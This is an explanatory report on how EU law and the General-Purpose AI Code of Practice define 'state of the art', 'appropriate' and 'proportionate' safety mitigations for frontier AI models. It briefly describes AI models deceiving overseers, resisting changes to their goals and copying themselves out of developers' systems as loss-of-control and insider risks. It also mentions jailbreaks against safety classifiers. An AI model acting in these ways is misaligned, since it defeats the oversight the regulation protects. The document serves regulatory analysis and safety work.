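# Proportionate and state-of-the-art safety mitigations for frontier AI: what the terms mean in regulation and how they are judged

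## The rules on mitigating risk from frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A small number of companies develop them. A model that helps a biologist plan an experiment, or an engineer find a flaw in a program, can give much the same help to someone who intends harm, and lawmakers in the European Union and the United States have begun to require developers to reduce that kind of risk. The EU's main instrument is the AI Act, a regulation that entered into force on 1 August 2024. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out in more detail what developers of the most advanced models should do. Both texts use a few flexible terms to describe how far a company must go: "state of the art", "adequate", "appropriate", "proportionate" and "acceptable". What a company must do depends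 heavily on which term applies to which duty, and the texts match terms to duties less strictly than one might expect.

### Which models the rules cover

The Act has separate rules for AI systems, which are finished products such as chatbots, and for the models inside them. A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that other businesses can build into their own products. Its "provider" is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, wherever the company is based. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. The Commission allows exceptions in both directions.

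Every provider of a general-purpose AI model must prepare some documents, including technical documentation and a summary of the training content. Only a much smaller group, the providers of general-purpose AI models *with systemic risk*, must also mitigate risk.

The legal definition of systemic risk has three parts, and a risk must meet them all. It must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And the harm must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, the sequence of businesses that build on the model and sell to one another. The first part narrows the definition considerably. A danger that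 any modest chatbot poses to the same degree is not a systemic risk in this sense, though it may be serious and other laws may cover it.

A general-purpose model can be classed as posing systemic risk in two ways. First, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the rule-of-thumb threshold for a general-purpose model. The provider must then notify the European Commission within two weeks. It may argue in the notification that its model is nonetheless less capable than the most advanced ones, and if the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when the provider is told of the decision. Second, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria it lists include capability evaluation results, the number of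 users, scalability and access to tools. A provider that releases its model openly, for anyone to download, is exempt from some of the general paperwork but from none of the systemic-risk duties.

### Mitigations and the four named risks

A mitigation is a measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe. Safety mitigations change what the model does or how people use it. For example, a developer might train its model to refuse requests for help with making a nerve agent. Security mitigations protect the model itself. A developer might give only a few employees access to the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, to prevent anyone from stealing them. Safety mitigations depend on security mitigations because someone who steals the weights can retrain the model until it no longer refuses anything.

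The Safety and Security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) gives a longer list of example safety mitigations. It includes cleaning training data, monitoring and filtering a model's inputs and outputs, and staging access so that vetted users get the model first and the weights stay private at least at the start. It also includes techniques that would give quantitative guarantees about a model's behaviour, and ways for AI agents to identify themselves to one another. Some of these are routine engineering, and others are still mostly research. Companies that sign the Code (its "signatories") commit to an appropriate set of safety mitigations, rather than to every item on the list. To be appropriate, the set must, among other things, hold up well enough against people trying to break it.

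For security, each signatory specifies which attackers it means to keep out. These must include insiders, whether a disgruntled employee or an AI model trying to copy itself out of the developer's systems. They must also include outside groups without state backing, defined as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to one million euros on an attack. A model is exempt if it is less capable than some model whose weights anyone can already download, presumably because a thief would gain little from it. A third group of measures, governance mitigations, includes assigning responsibility for risk to named managers and reporting incidents.

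Signatories must use a structured process to identify systemic risks, considering anything from major accidents to threats to democratic processes. Every signatory must include the same four risks on its list, regardless of the results.

The first risk is that a model enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents, for instance by letting untrained people do work that used to require specialist training. The second, cyber offence, is the risk that a model enables large, sophisticated attacks on computer systems, including those that run critical infrastructure. A model might, for instance, find vulnerabilities and write the code to exploit them automatically. Harmful manipulation is the strategic distortion of what people believe or do, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. The drafters single out long exchanges in which the person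 cannot reasonably detect the influence. Loss of control is the risk that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

Loss of control may come from the model's own behaviour, such as deceiving its overseers or resisting changes to its goals, and filtering users' requests does little to prevent that. The other three risks mostly involve a person using the model to do harm, which refusals, filters and vetted access can help prevent. A set of safeguards can therefore be strong against one named risk and nearly irrelevant to another.

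### Where each standard stands in the law

The relevant wording is in Articles 55 and 56 of the AI Act. Article 55 lists the duties of providers of models with systemic risk. Article 56 sets out what a code of practice should contain and is addressed to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers.

| Provision | Subject | Standard in the text |
|---|---|---|
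| Article 55(1)(a) | Evaluating the model | Protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art" |
| Article 55(1)(b) | Assessing and mitigating systemic risks | None |
| Article 55(1)(c) | Reporting serious incidents | "Without undue delay" |
| Article 55(1)(d) | Cybersecurity of the model and its physical infrastructure | An "adequate level" |
| Article 56(2)(d) | Measures in a code of practice for assessing and managing systemic risks | "Proportionate to the risks" |

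In the Act, "state of the art" is a standard for the protocols and tools a provider uses to evaluate its model. Point (a) also requires adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) with a view to identifying and mitigating systemic risks, but mitigation there is the purpose of the testing, and the standard applies to the testing itself. The duty to mitigate is in point (b), which says "assess and mitigate" with no qualifying adjective.

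*Recital 114*, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, gives a little guidance. It says that providers should continuously assess and mitigate systemic risks, including by "taking appropriate measures" over the model's whole lifecycle. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but a recital creates no duty by itself, and this one uses "appropriate" rather than "state of the art". None of these provisions explicitly says that safety mitigations must be state of the art.

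The text of point (b) alone does not settle whether its unqualified duty to mitigate is more lenient or stricter than a state-of-the-art duty. It could be read as requiring only a sincere effort. It could also be read as stricter, since a provider that had done everything the field knows how to do, and still had a dangerous model, could not rely on any wording in point (b) to excuse it.

Article 55 similarly requires "adequate" cybersecurity without specifying what it must be adequate to. The EU used the same word when it amended the Act in 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Among other changes, the amendment bans certain AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Some systems are exempt if they have reasonable and adequate safeguards. Under a recital, safeguards are adequate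 if they align with state-of-the-art measures and demonstrably prevent such material or make it sufficiently less likely. A lawyer could cite this as evidence of what EU legislators mean by "adequate", but the definition probably does not carry over to Article 55, because the recital applies only to the ban and the legislators left Article 55 unchanged.

Proportionality is addressed indirectly, in Article 56(2)(d) on the content of codes of practice. The AI Office and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together the member states, must aim for measures that are proportionate to the risks and take account of their severity and probability. This provision does not mention the provider's budget. Article 56(5) allows for differences in company size and capacity in performance indicators and reporting.

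The Code sets a standard for safety mitigations, which Article 55(1)(b) lacks. Signatories commit to "appropriate" mitigations, which the Code defines in a way that can mean best practice, the state of the art or something beyond it. In the Code's first recital, Samwald and colleagues add that appropriate measures will "often" have to match or exceed the state of the art, except where a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the systemic risk. The idea that frontier developers in Europe owe state-of-the-art safeguards comes from this qualified statement, in a document that no company has to sign. The Code's requirement for model evaluations is stricter and follows the Act more closely, since they must always be at least state of the art.

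### The legal status of the Code

Independent experts drafted the Code with input from many outside parties. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last concerns systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the Board have confirmed that the Code is an adequate voluntary tool for demonstrating compliance with the Act. The Commission promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance another way.

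This benefit is not a presumption of conformity, although some papers describe it as one. The difference matters in practice because, under a presumption of conformity, the authorities start from the position that a company complies and need grounds to conclude otherwise. Article 55(2) of the AI Act gives that advantage to providers that comply with a European harmonised standard, a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request, and only as far as the standard covers the duty in question. Under the same paragraph, providers "may rely on" codes of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. The Code's statement of objectives acknowledges that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". In July 2026 the legislators confirmed in the recitals to the European Union's omnibus law that codes of practice have limited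 legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity".

They gave this as a reason for changing Article 56(6). The old version allowed the Commission to approve a code through an implementing act, a binding legal measure, giving the code general validity across the EU. The new version removes that power. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the duties in the Act, taking the utmost account of the Board's opinion, and publishes its assessment. A signatory that follows the Code in full therefore has good evidence that it complies with Article 55, but the AI Office can still find a breach.

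A provider that does not sign has the same duties, but it must show "alternative adequate means of compliance". In practice, it has to present its own measures and argue that they are adequate, without a template that the Commission has already accepted. The Commission then assesses those arguments.

The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code. The large model developers among them are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The others are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, IBM, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it complies with the transparency and copyright rules. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are not on the list. The Safety and Security chapter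 matters only to the few companies whose models carry systemic risk, so the number of signatories is a poor measure of the Code's reach on safety. Most of those few companies have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

### The timetable

The duties in Article 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them, including through fines, until 2 August 2026. The AI Office promised that, during that first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Providers of models that were already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

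The omnibus law entered into force on 27 July 2026, just before the second of these dates. It postponed the main requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category defined largely by what a system is for. Those requirements now start on 2 December 2027 for one group of systems and on 2 August 2028 for another. The dates for general-purpose models did not change, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini pointed out to its clients in the WSGR Data Advisor. On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, the lawyer Andreas Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

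### The order of judgement

Anyone judging a developer's safeguards under these texts has to answer several questions in order, because each answer depends on the one before. The first is which rule applies. The second is what the state of the art is, since an assessor cannot tell whether a measure is appropriate without knowing what better measures exist. The third is whether the measure is proportionate to the size of the risk. The fourth is what level of risk is acceptable, because the Code defines the purpose of mitigations as keeping risks acceptable and leaves each signatory to propose and justify its own criteria. Measuring how much risk the safeguards remove is useful only once that level is set, and the result shows whether the developer must do more. The developer first makes this assessment of its own model. The AI Office can then repeat it, and the Court of Justice of the European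 Union makes the final decision on what the Act means.

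## Establishing what the state of the art requires

An assessor who knows which rule applies must then find out which safeguards existed for a given risk on a given date, and how good they were. The AI Act uses the phrase "state of the art" without defining it. Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* that neither the Act nor the Code explains how to decide which measures qualify, or how to settle disagreements about them. The Code does define the phrase, along with two others that are easy to confuse with it.

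### The Code's definitions

In the Code's glossary, Samwald and colleagues rank measures on three levels. "Best practice" is what providers of models with systemic risk accept, at a given time, as the best way to assess and mitigate that risk. "State of the art" is "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". The highest level is "more innovative" measures, which go beyond the state of the art. The glossary does not explain what would qualify for this level, but the most likely candidate is a method that a developer has invented and nobody outside the company has seen.

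The Code distinguishes "best practice" from "state of the art", although the terms mean nearly the same thing in everyday speech. A measure becomes best practice when providers accept it, but it can be state of the art even if no provider has adopted it.

"Appropriate" covers all three levels. A measure is appropriate if it is "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something newer. Best practice may therefore be enough for some risks, while others may require more than the state of the art. The definition also seems to make best practice the minimum, since it is the lowest level mentioned. A developer would struggle to call its filter appropriate if it were plainly worse than the filters its competitors accept.

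Recital (a) raises the expectation, since under it developers will "often" need at least the state of the art. The only exception it names is for a less advanced method that can conclusively rule out the risk. If a risk arises from a single feature of a developer's service, the developer can conclusively rule it out by removing the feature, which takes no research. A filter that has stopped every attack so far does not meet that standard, because someone may still find a new attack.

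The word "often" is less precise. It implies that best practice will sometimes be enough even though some systemic risk remains, but the recital doesn't specify when. An assessor would probably allow few such cases, since under recital (i) signatories should interpret every commitment in light of the objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. But a recital is weaker than a commitment, so a developer could reasonably dispute that reading.

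### Where the Code requires the state of the art

Some of the Code's measures leave no room for that argument, because they require the state of the art expressly.

| Part of the Code | Subject | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Measures 1.1 and 1.3 | The Safety and Security Framework, a developer's written plan for managing systemic risk | State of the art |
| Measure 3.2 | Model evaluations | At least state of the art |
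| Measures 3.3 and 3.4 | Modelling how a harm could come about, and estimating its probability and severity | At least state of the art |
| Appendix 2.2 | Benchmarks for showing that a model is no riskier than an earlier one | At least state of the art |
| Appendix 3.2 | Elicitation, the work of drawing out everything a model can do during a test | At least state of the art |
| Appendix 3.3 | Techniques for testing whether safety mitigations work | At least state of the art |
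| Measure 5.1 | Safety mitigations | Appropriate |
| Measure 6.2 | Security mitigations | Appropriate |

Developers must generally use the best available methods to find out how dangerous a model is, but have more freedom in how they make it safer. Article 55 of the Act makes the same distinction.

The testing requirements limit a developer's freedom to choose its mitigations, because the best known methods of attack largely determine how good a defence has to be. Under Measure 5.1, a developer may rely on a simple keyword filter to block questions about nerve agents. But Appendix 3.3 requires it to test the filter with state-of-the-art techniques, including attempts to get around it, and the more its case for releasing the model depends on the filter, the more thorough the testing must be. A keyword filter would quickly fail such a test, and the developer could no longer count on it.

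The difference still matters in a dispute. To challenge a developer's use of an outdated evaluation method, the AI Office would only need to show that the method was below the state of the art. For an outdated safety mitigation, the Office would also need to show that the mitigation was not good enough for its purpose, for instance because it left the risk at an unacceptable level.

### Older legal meanings of the phrase

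Lawmakers have used phrases like this for decades, and the best-known attempt to distinguish them comes from a German case about a nuclear reactor. In December 1972 the authorities granted a first partial permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, and the owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. German law allowed a licence only if the operator took every necessary precaution in light of existing scientific knowledge and technology. An administrative court thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria for such a dangerous technology, and referred the question to the Federal Constitutional Court. In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), that court upheld the wording and described three standards a legislature can choose from.

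The least demanding standard is the "generally recognised rules of technology". To apply it, an agency or court only has to find out what most practising technicians think, which is fairly easy, but the standard lags behind new developments. The next is the "state of technology" (*Stand der Technik*), which English translations usually render as "state of the art". It requires neither general recognition nor confirmation in practice, so the authorities have to work out the technical facts for themselves, which is harder. The most demanding is the "state of science and technology", which the nuclear law uses. According to the full German judgment, if scientists consider a precaution necessary and engineers cannot yet build it, the authorities must refuse the licence.

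The judges knew that such phrases leave agencies and courts to decide much of what the law requires. They accepted this because rigid rules, even if it were possible to write them, would hold back both technical progress and the protection of people's rights.

The Code's "best practice" closely resembles the recognised rules of technology, except that it depends on the opinion of a few companies rather than a whole profession. Its "state of the art" is harder to classify. Like the German state of technology, it does not depend on general recognition, but its reference to "the forefront of relevant research" also resembles the state of science and technology. It probably falls between the two, closer to the state of technology, because the definition does not oblige a developer to use a safeguard that nobody can build yet. The Code's version of the nuclear law's harshest consequence is in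 a separate rule, which allows a signatory to go ahead with a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable.

Elsewhere, EU law sets a lower standard. The EU's medical-device regulation refers to the "generally acknowledged state of the art", and Article 8 of the AI Act uses the same phrase for high-risk systems. When the Commission asked the European standards bodies to write AI standards, it defined the state of the art as a developed stage of technical capability that is "accepted as good practice in technology". The definition, as quoted in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), does not necessarily include the latest research "still in an experimental stage". Its wording closely follows ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices. This definition is much closer to what the Code calls best practice than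 to what it calls the state of the art.

The same phrase therefore has two meanings in EU AI policy, and a company that has not signed the Code could argue for the less demanding one. The best textual reply is that Article 55 omits the words "generally acknowledged", which the legislators included in Article 8. The Code's definition is also preferable for frontier models on practical grounds, because a standard that depends on general agreement may require very little in a young field. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), an analysis of the draft Act, concluded that it was probably too early for a generally acknowledged state of the art in AI risk management.

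Under Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation that handles personal data must choose appropriate security measures, taking into account the state of the art, the cost of implementation, the nature of the processing and the risk to people. It can therefore decline a better measure because of the price. The Code's definition of the state of the art does not mention cost, so a safeguard can be state of the art even if it is expensive. Whether the developer must pay for it depends on proportionality.

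The most practical of the older models comes from IT security. TeleTrusT, a German industry association, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, have published guidance that treats the three German standards as stages a security measure passes through. Experts rate each measure on how widely specialists recognise it and how well proven it is in practice. A method can move through the stages without changing. It starts as scientific knowledge, becomes state of the art when it reaches the market, and joins the recognised rules once it is familiar and standards describe it.

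### Finding the level on a given date

An assessor first has to choose the date for which to establish the state of the art. For a new model this is the day of release, since it would be unfair to judge the developer by methods that appeared later. But signatories commit to appropriate safety mitigations over the model's entire lifecycle, so the date has to be updated for as long as the model is in use, and a safeguard that was adequate at launch may fall short two years later.

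The assessor also has to describe the safeguard by its purpose. For example, "stopping users of a hosted model from getting detailed help with a biological weapon" is a better description than "content filter", because it allows a comparison between filters, refusal training, cleaning the training data and restricting access to vetted users. The way the developer releases the model matters too, as Measure 5.1 recognises, since a filter on the developer's servers does nothing once people can download the model and run it without the filter.

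The next step is to search for alternative safeguards. Measure 3.1 already requires signatories to gather information about each systemic risk, through methods such as literature reviews, market analyses and expert interviews, and they should find most of the known safeguards in the same search. The evidence comes in several forms, which support different conclusions.

*Research papers* show that a method can work, at least in the tests its inventors chose. They are the main evidence of where the forefront is. Eder and colleagues argue that a claim to be state of the art should rest on validation by the wider community of experts rather than on acceptance by providers. In its summary of their memo, The Future Society (2026), a think tank that helped write it, lists peer review, independent reproduction and the structured collection of expert opinion as ways to provide this validation.

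*Competitors' disclosures* show that a method is practical at scale, and they are the main evidence of best practice. Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. Signatories may leave out details that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information, so an assessor should not conclude that a company lacks a safeguard because its summary omits it.

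*Technical standards* show what a committee could agree on some time ago. A developer that falls below a relevant standard needs to explain why, but meeting the standard does not show that a developer is at the forefront. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) points out that the Commission's definition is also close to circular, because it is unclear whether standards are supposed to follow the state of the art or determine it.

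*Official guidance* matters because signatories agree to interpret the Safety and Security chapter in line with any guidance from the AI Office on the Act. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) suggests what detailed guidance could look like. It analyses the wording, context and purpose of the Code's commitment on who inside a company is responsible for risk, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and provides a checklist. The Code contains nothing as specific for safety mitigations, but for security it points signatories to a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting model weights. According to the European Commission, signatories can also exchange information in a Signatory Taskforce chaired by the AI Office.

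If a competitor keeps a better safeguard secret, other developers cannot reasonably be faulted for not using it. Eder and colleagues include availability among their three criteria for the state of the art, meaning that other providers must be able to adopt the measure in practice. But publishing a detailed description of a filter can help people evade it, and The Future Society suggests that partial disclosure may be enough. A developer can also rely on its own secret method, but it must then describe the method to the AI Office in its Model Report and explain how it meets Measure 5.1.

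Their second criterion, verifiability, deals with methods that nobody has tested properly. A method from a promising paper may well be at the forefront of research, but a developer cannot use it to justify releasing a dangerous model until it has withstood serious attempts to defeat it. Until then, it makes more sense to use it in addition to safeguards with a track record.

The third criterion, proportionality, is more questionable. The memo proposes that a state-of-the-art measure should offer the best available trade-off between effectiveness and burden, with more costly measures justified where risks are high or uncertain. This would make cost part of the definition, so an assessor who then asked whether the measure was proportionate would be counting cost twice. It is cleaner to list the state of the art and cost as separate considerations, as the GDPR does.

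### Review and records

Under Measure 1.3, signatories must keep the Framework at least state of the art. They reassess it every twelve months after placing a model on the market, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe that it no longer works or they are not following it. The assessment must also cover the next twelve months. Signatories generally also update the Model Report every six months for their most capable models.

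Certain events call for an earlier update of the Model Report. The Code's examples include a development that materially improves the state of the art in evaluation methods, but not one that improves safety mitigations. If a competitor publishes a much better filter, the Code does not expressly require a signatory to reopen its decision before the next scheduled review. The list is not exhaustive, but the omission fits the general pattern of stricter rules for measuring risk than for reducing it.

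Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep a detailed description of their safety mitigations for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. They must also keep track of their key decisions and, if they rely on a particular best practice, state-of-the-art measure or more innovative measure to comply with the Code, their justification for choosing it. They need not store these justifications in one place, but must be able to compile them if the AI Office asks.

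A developer must justify its choice at every level, so writing "industry standard" is not enough. A useful record would give the date of the search, the alternatives the developer found, the evidence for each, and the reasons for rejecting any that seemed better. Without the date, an AI Office official reading the file years later could not tell whether the developer had overlooked a method or the method did not exist yet.

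### An example: classifiers for weapons requests

The history of classifiers shows how quickly a safeguard can move through the levels. A classifier here is an additional AI model that checks users' requests and the main model's answers, and blocks anything that looks like help with a chemical or biological weapon. Developers had used simpler moderation filters for years, but people regularly found "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training.

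In January 2025 Anthropic published a paper on a method it called Constitutional Classifiers. The researchers listed permitted and forbidden kinds of content, used a language model to generate many examples of each, and trained classifiers on those examples. An early prototype resisted paid attackers well but needed a lot of computation and refused too many harmless requests. An improved version raised the refusal rate on real user traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

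The Code did not exist in early 2025, but under its definitions these classifiers were state of the art because they were at the forefront of published research. They were not yet best practice because other providers had not accepted them as the best approach. A competitor could have reasonably objected that one company's results were weak grounds for adding nearly a quarter to its computing bill.

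Anthropic began using classifiers of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. In July OpenAI described a similar arrangement for its ChatGPT agent, in which a fast classifier picked out conversations about biology and a slower model checked whether the answer was dangerous. In August xAI reported using filters against biological and chemical weapons requests for Grok 4. When the duties in Article 55 began to apply on 2 August 2025, at least two of the leading developers were using dedicated classifiers for this risk. A developer of a similarly capable hosted model without anything comparable would already have needed a good explanation for the omission.

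In January 2026 Anthropic published a second version. It screens all traffic with a low-compute check of the main model's internal activity and sends only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier, which reads the question and answer together. Anthropic reported that this system refused 0.05% of real traffic and added about 1% to computing costs.

This changed what an assessor should expect. Having any classifier had become best practice for hosted models with dangerous knowledge of biology, and the state of the art was now a classifier that considers the whole exchange and costs very little to run. The second version's low cost also removed most of the financial argument against using a classifier. A developer that installed the original system in early 2025 and did not update it would have fallen from the state of the art to best practice within a year.

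The figures on cost and refusals come from Anthropic's own data on its users, so another company might get different results. They also don't measure how well the classifiers stop determined attackers, which needs separate evidence. Classifiers of this kind apply only to one of the Code's four named risks, and only to models that the developer hosts itself. For loss of control, no safeguard has yet moved as clearly from research paper to common practice.

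### Objections to the standard

A common complaint is that the state of the art moves faster than anyone can audit it. Anthropic's two papers came out about a year apart, which is also the normal interval between Framework assessments, so a developer could miss a whole generation of safeguards between reviews. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, an October 2026 post by the British government's AI Security Institute, states more broadly that recent progress in AI has outpaced several of the practices used to manage its risks.

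Fixing a date for each judgement partly answers this complaint, because a developer then only has to show that it was up to date when it made its decision. But the regulator has to know what "up to date" meant on that day. When the Code came out in July 2025, its chairs and vice-chairs warned in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page that it was "nobody's job" at the AI Office to follow developments at the frontier. They asked for a foresight unit, continuing guidance and a review of the Code about every two years. The Future Society has since proposed a register of current state-of-the-art measures, with restricted access to the sensitive details. The AI Office would maintain it and could ask the Act's panel of independent scientists for an opinion on disputed entries. A dated register would make the standard much easier for both developers and the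 AI Office to apply.

Another worry is that a handful of companies set the standard for themselves. The chairs drafted the chapter assuming it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, and the Code defines best practice as whatever those providers accept, so a weak practice would qualify if they all accepted it. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues more broadly that providers still partly decide for themselves what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing, so the AI Office is enforcing definitions it has little power over. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them.

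The definition of "state of the art" offers some protection, because it does not depend on the providers' agreement. An academic group could publish a better safeguard and raise the standard for everyone. In practice, however, only the large developers can test a safeguard on millions of real conversations, and the classifier example rests almost entirely on what companies chose to publish. Independent reproduction would help, but outside researchers need access to the models for that. (American courts face a related question when a company defends itself by pointing to the custom of its industry.)

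A third objection is that a standard based on the forefront of research favors new methods, even though a safeguard that has been used for years can be safer than one just published. The Code deals with this fairly well for safety mitigations. They only have to be appropriate, which includes being robust enough under attack, and an untested idea cannot meet that condition. Under recital (f), if a provider can demonstrate equal or better safety by other, more efficient means, those means should count as *advancing* the state of the art. Demonstrating this may be difficult when there is no agreed way to measure safety.

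The objection is stronger for evaluations, which must always be at least state of the art. But the Code also requires evaluations to be reproducible, accurate within the test setting and informative about behaviour outside it, and a new method will often fall short on at least one of these.

The most serious objection is that the best available safeguards may still be inadequate. The state of the art is judged against what others know how to do, so if nobody knows how to control a risk, a developer can meet that standard and still have a dangerous model. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* similarly argues that the Commission's definition gives no principled reason for drawing the line in any particular place. The German judges avoided the problem in Kalkar because the nuclear law did not limit the necessary precautions to what engineers could already build. The Code avoids it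 by making acceptable risk a separate condition, so using the best available safeguards does not by itself entitle a signatory to release a model.

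## Testing whether a mitigation is proportionate

An assessor who knows which safeguards exist must still determine how many of them a developer has to use. EU law addresses this through proportionality, which here means both a limit on what a regulator may demand and a standard for how much effort a developer must make.

### A limit on regulators and a scale for developers

Proportionality is a general principle of EU law that binds public authorities. When the AI Office asks a provider for documents, requires a test or presses for a new safeguard, it must not demand more than the purpose justifies. The Office's first formal requests to providers were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler found them less simple than the title suggested. A provider could object that such a request was disproportionate.

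The other meaning of "proportionate" comes from Article 56(2)(d) of the AI Act, which requires the measures in a code of practice to be proportionate to the risks. Recital (c) of the Code applies this to signatories by calling for more scrutiny as systemic risk increases, especially in documentation and reporting.

Proportionality can require developers to do more or allow them to do less. Signatories run light tests throughout a model's life and must broaden or deepen the assessment if the results are worrying. They may phase in security measures, as long as these keep pace with the model's growing capabilities. If a new model is no riskier than one whose risks the developer has already found acceptable, the developer does not have to get an outside evaluation or publish a summary of its Model Report.

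A developer that calls a safeguard disproportionate could therefore mean that the AI Office has no right to insist on it, or that the risk is too small to need it. The burden on the company is relevant to the first claim but not to the second, because it does not make the risk any smaller.

### The three-part legal test

EU lawyers judge whether a public measure is proportionate by asking whether it is suitable, necessary and balanced. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) explains each step. The test would apply, for example, if the AI Office told a provider to have outside experts spend a month trying to make its model write malicious code.

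The demand is *suitable* if it pursues a legitimate aim of the law behind it, does so consistently, and is at least minimally effective. A month of expert attacks would probably pass, but a written quiz on the history of hacking would fail because the score would be almost no evidence of the danger.

The month of expert attacks is *necessary* if no other option is equally effective and less burdensome. If an automated test could find the same weaknesses in two days, the Office would have to accept that test instead. A less burdensome test that misses half the weaknesses does not make the expert attacks unnecessary.

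It is *balanced* if the burden does not clearly outweigh the benefit. Here the provider can again argue for the cheaper, weaker test, on the grounds that the extra information from a month of attacks isn't worth the extra expense. The word "clearly" gives the regulator some discretion in close cases, and EU courts generally respect its judgement on complex technical questions.

The Code's definition of "appropriate" (Samwald and colleagues) borrows the words "suitable and necessary", which match the first two steps but not the third. The omission may be deliberate, in which case a signatory can choose the cheaper of two equally good safeguards, but cannot reject a safeguard as too expensive if it is the only one that works.

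The definition does not specify whether "necessary" has its technical legal meaning, though. In ordinary English, a necessary safeguard is one that the developer cannot do without. A lawyer could also argue that proportionality, including its balancing step, applies to the Code anyway as a general principle. The European Commission's report on the Code's rules about responsibility for risk gives this argument some support, because it interprets those rules using proportionality and the principle of *effet utile*, which favours the reading that makes a rule work in practice.

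### Applying the test to evaluations

The paper by Mougan and colleagues, published in *Science* on 19 February 2026, is the most detailed attempt to apply the test to frontier AI. It grew out of workshops that the AI Office convened. Several authors work for the Office, and others work at research organisations and companies that test AI models. They write in a personal capacity, so the paper isn't official guidance.

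The paper is about evaluations, not mitigations. It asks when a regulator may require a provider to run a particular test, and it measures the benefit of a test by its "informational value", meaning how much it reveals about the risk in question. The authors suggest four criteria:

- A *realistic* evaluation reflects the conditions of actual use. For cyberattacks, these include incomplete information, messy inputs and human behaviour.
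- A *sensitive* evaluation registers meaningful changes in performance. One that every model passes, or every model fails, is of little use.
- A *specific* evaluation measures capabilities that matter for the risk, such as those an attacker would need at some stage of an attack.
- A *rigorous* evaluation follows the science of measurement, so its results are valid and reliable.

These are matters of degree, and the authors propose deciding case by case how far a test must meet each one. The second is already hard to satisfy for cyber capabilities. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into exploits, programs that take advantage of those flaws. The Hacker News reported in *GPT-6 Astra Scores 100% on ExploitBench as OpenAI Blocks PoC Exploit Requests* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, up from 78.5% for its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The score is informative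 about Astra, but the same test could not show whether the next model is more dangerous, because no model can score higher.

Two kinds of burden count against a test. The first is intrusiveness, because a test may require access to sensitive parts of the model or interrupt the service for customers. The second is resources, which include the work of developing the test and the computing power, time and staff needed to run it.

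The paper plots the effectiveness of evaluations against their burden. Each evaluation method has its own curve, because a developer can run it with a few attempts and basic tools, or more thoroughly with a greater burden. Each point on a curve represents one evaluation. To be suitable, a point must lie above a minimum level of effectiveness. To be necessary, it must lie on the "Pareto frontier", the set of points for which no other option is at least as effective and less burdensome. Balancing then means picking one point on the frontier.

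The necessity step therefore eliminates only wasteful options and usually leaves several others, ranging from cheap and crude to expensive and thorough.

This comparison is also hard to carry out. One test may reveal more about how well a model finds flaws, and another more about how well it exploits them, so a single score cannot rank the tests. Results also vary with how each test is run. The paper recommends comparing tests on several measures and allowing for uncertainty in each. If the remaining differences are negligible, only the least burdensome test is necessary, but somebody still has to judge what counts as negligible.

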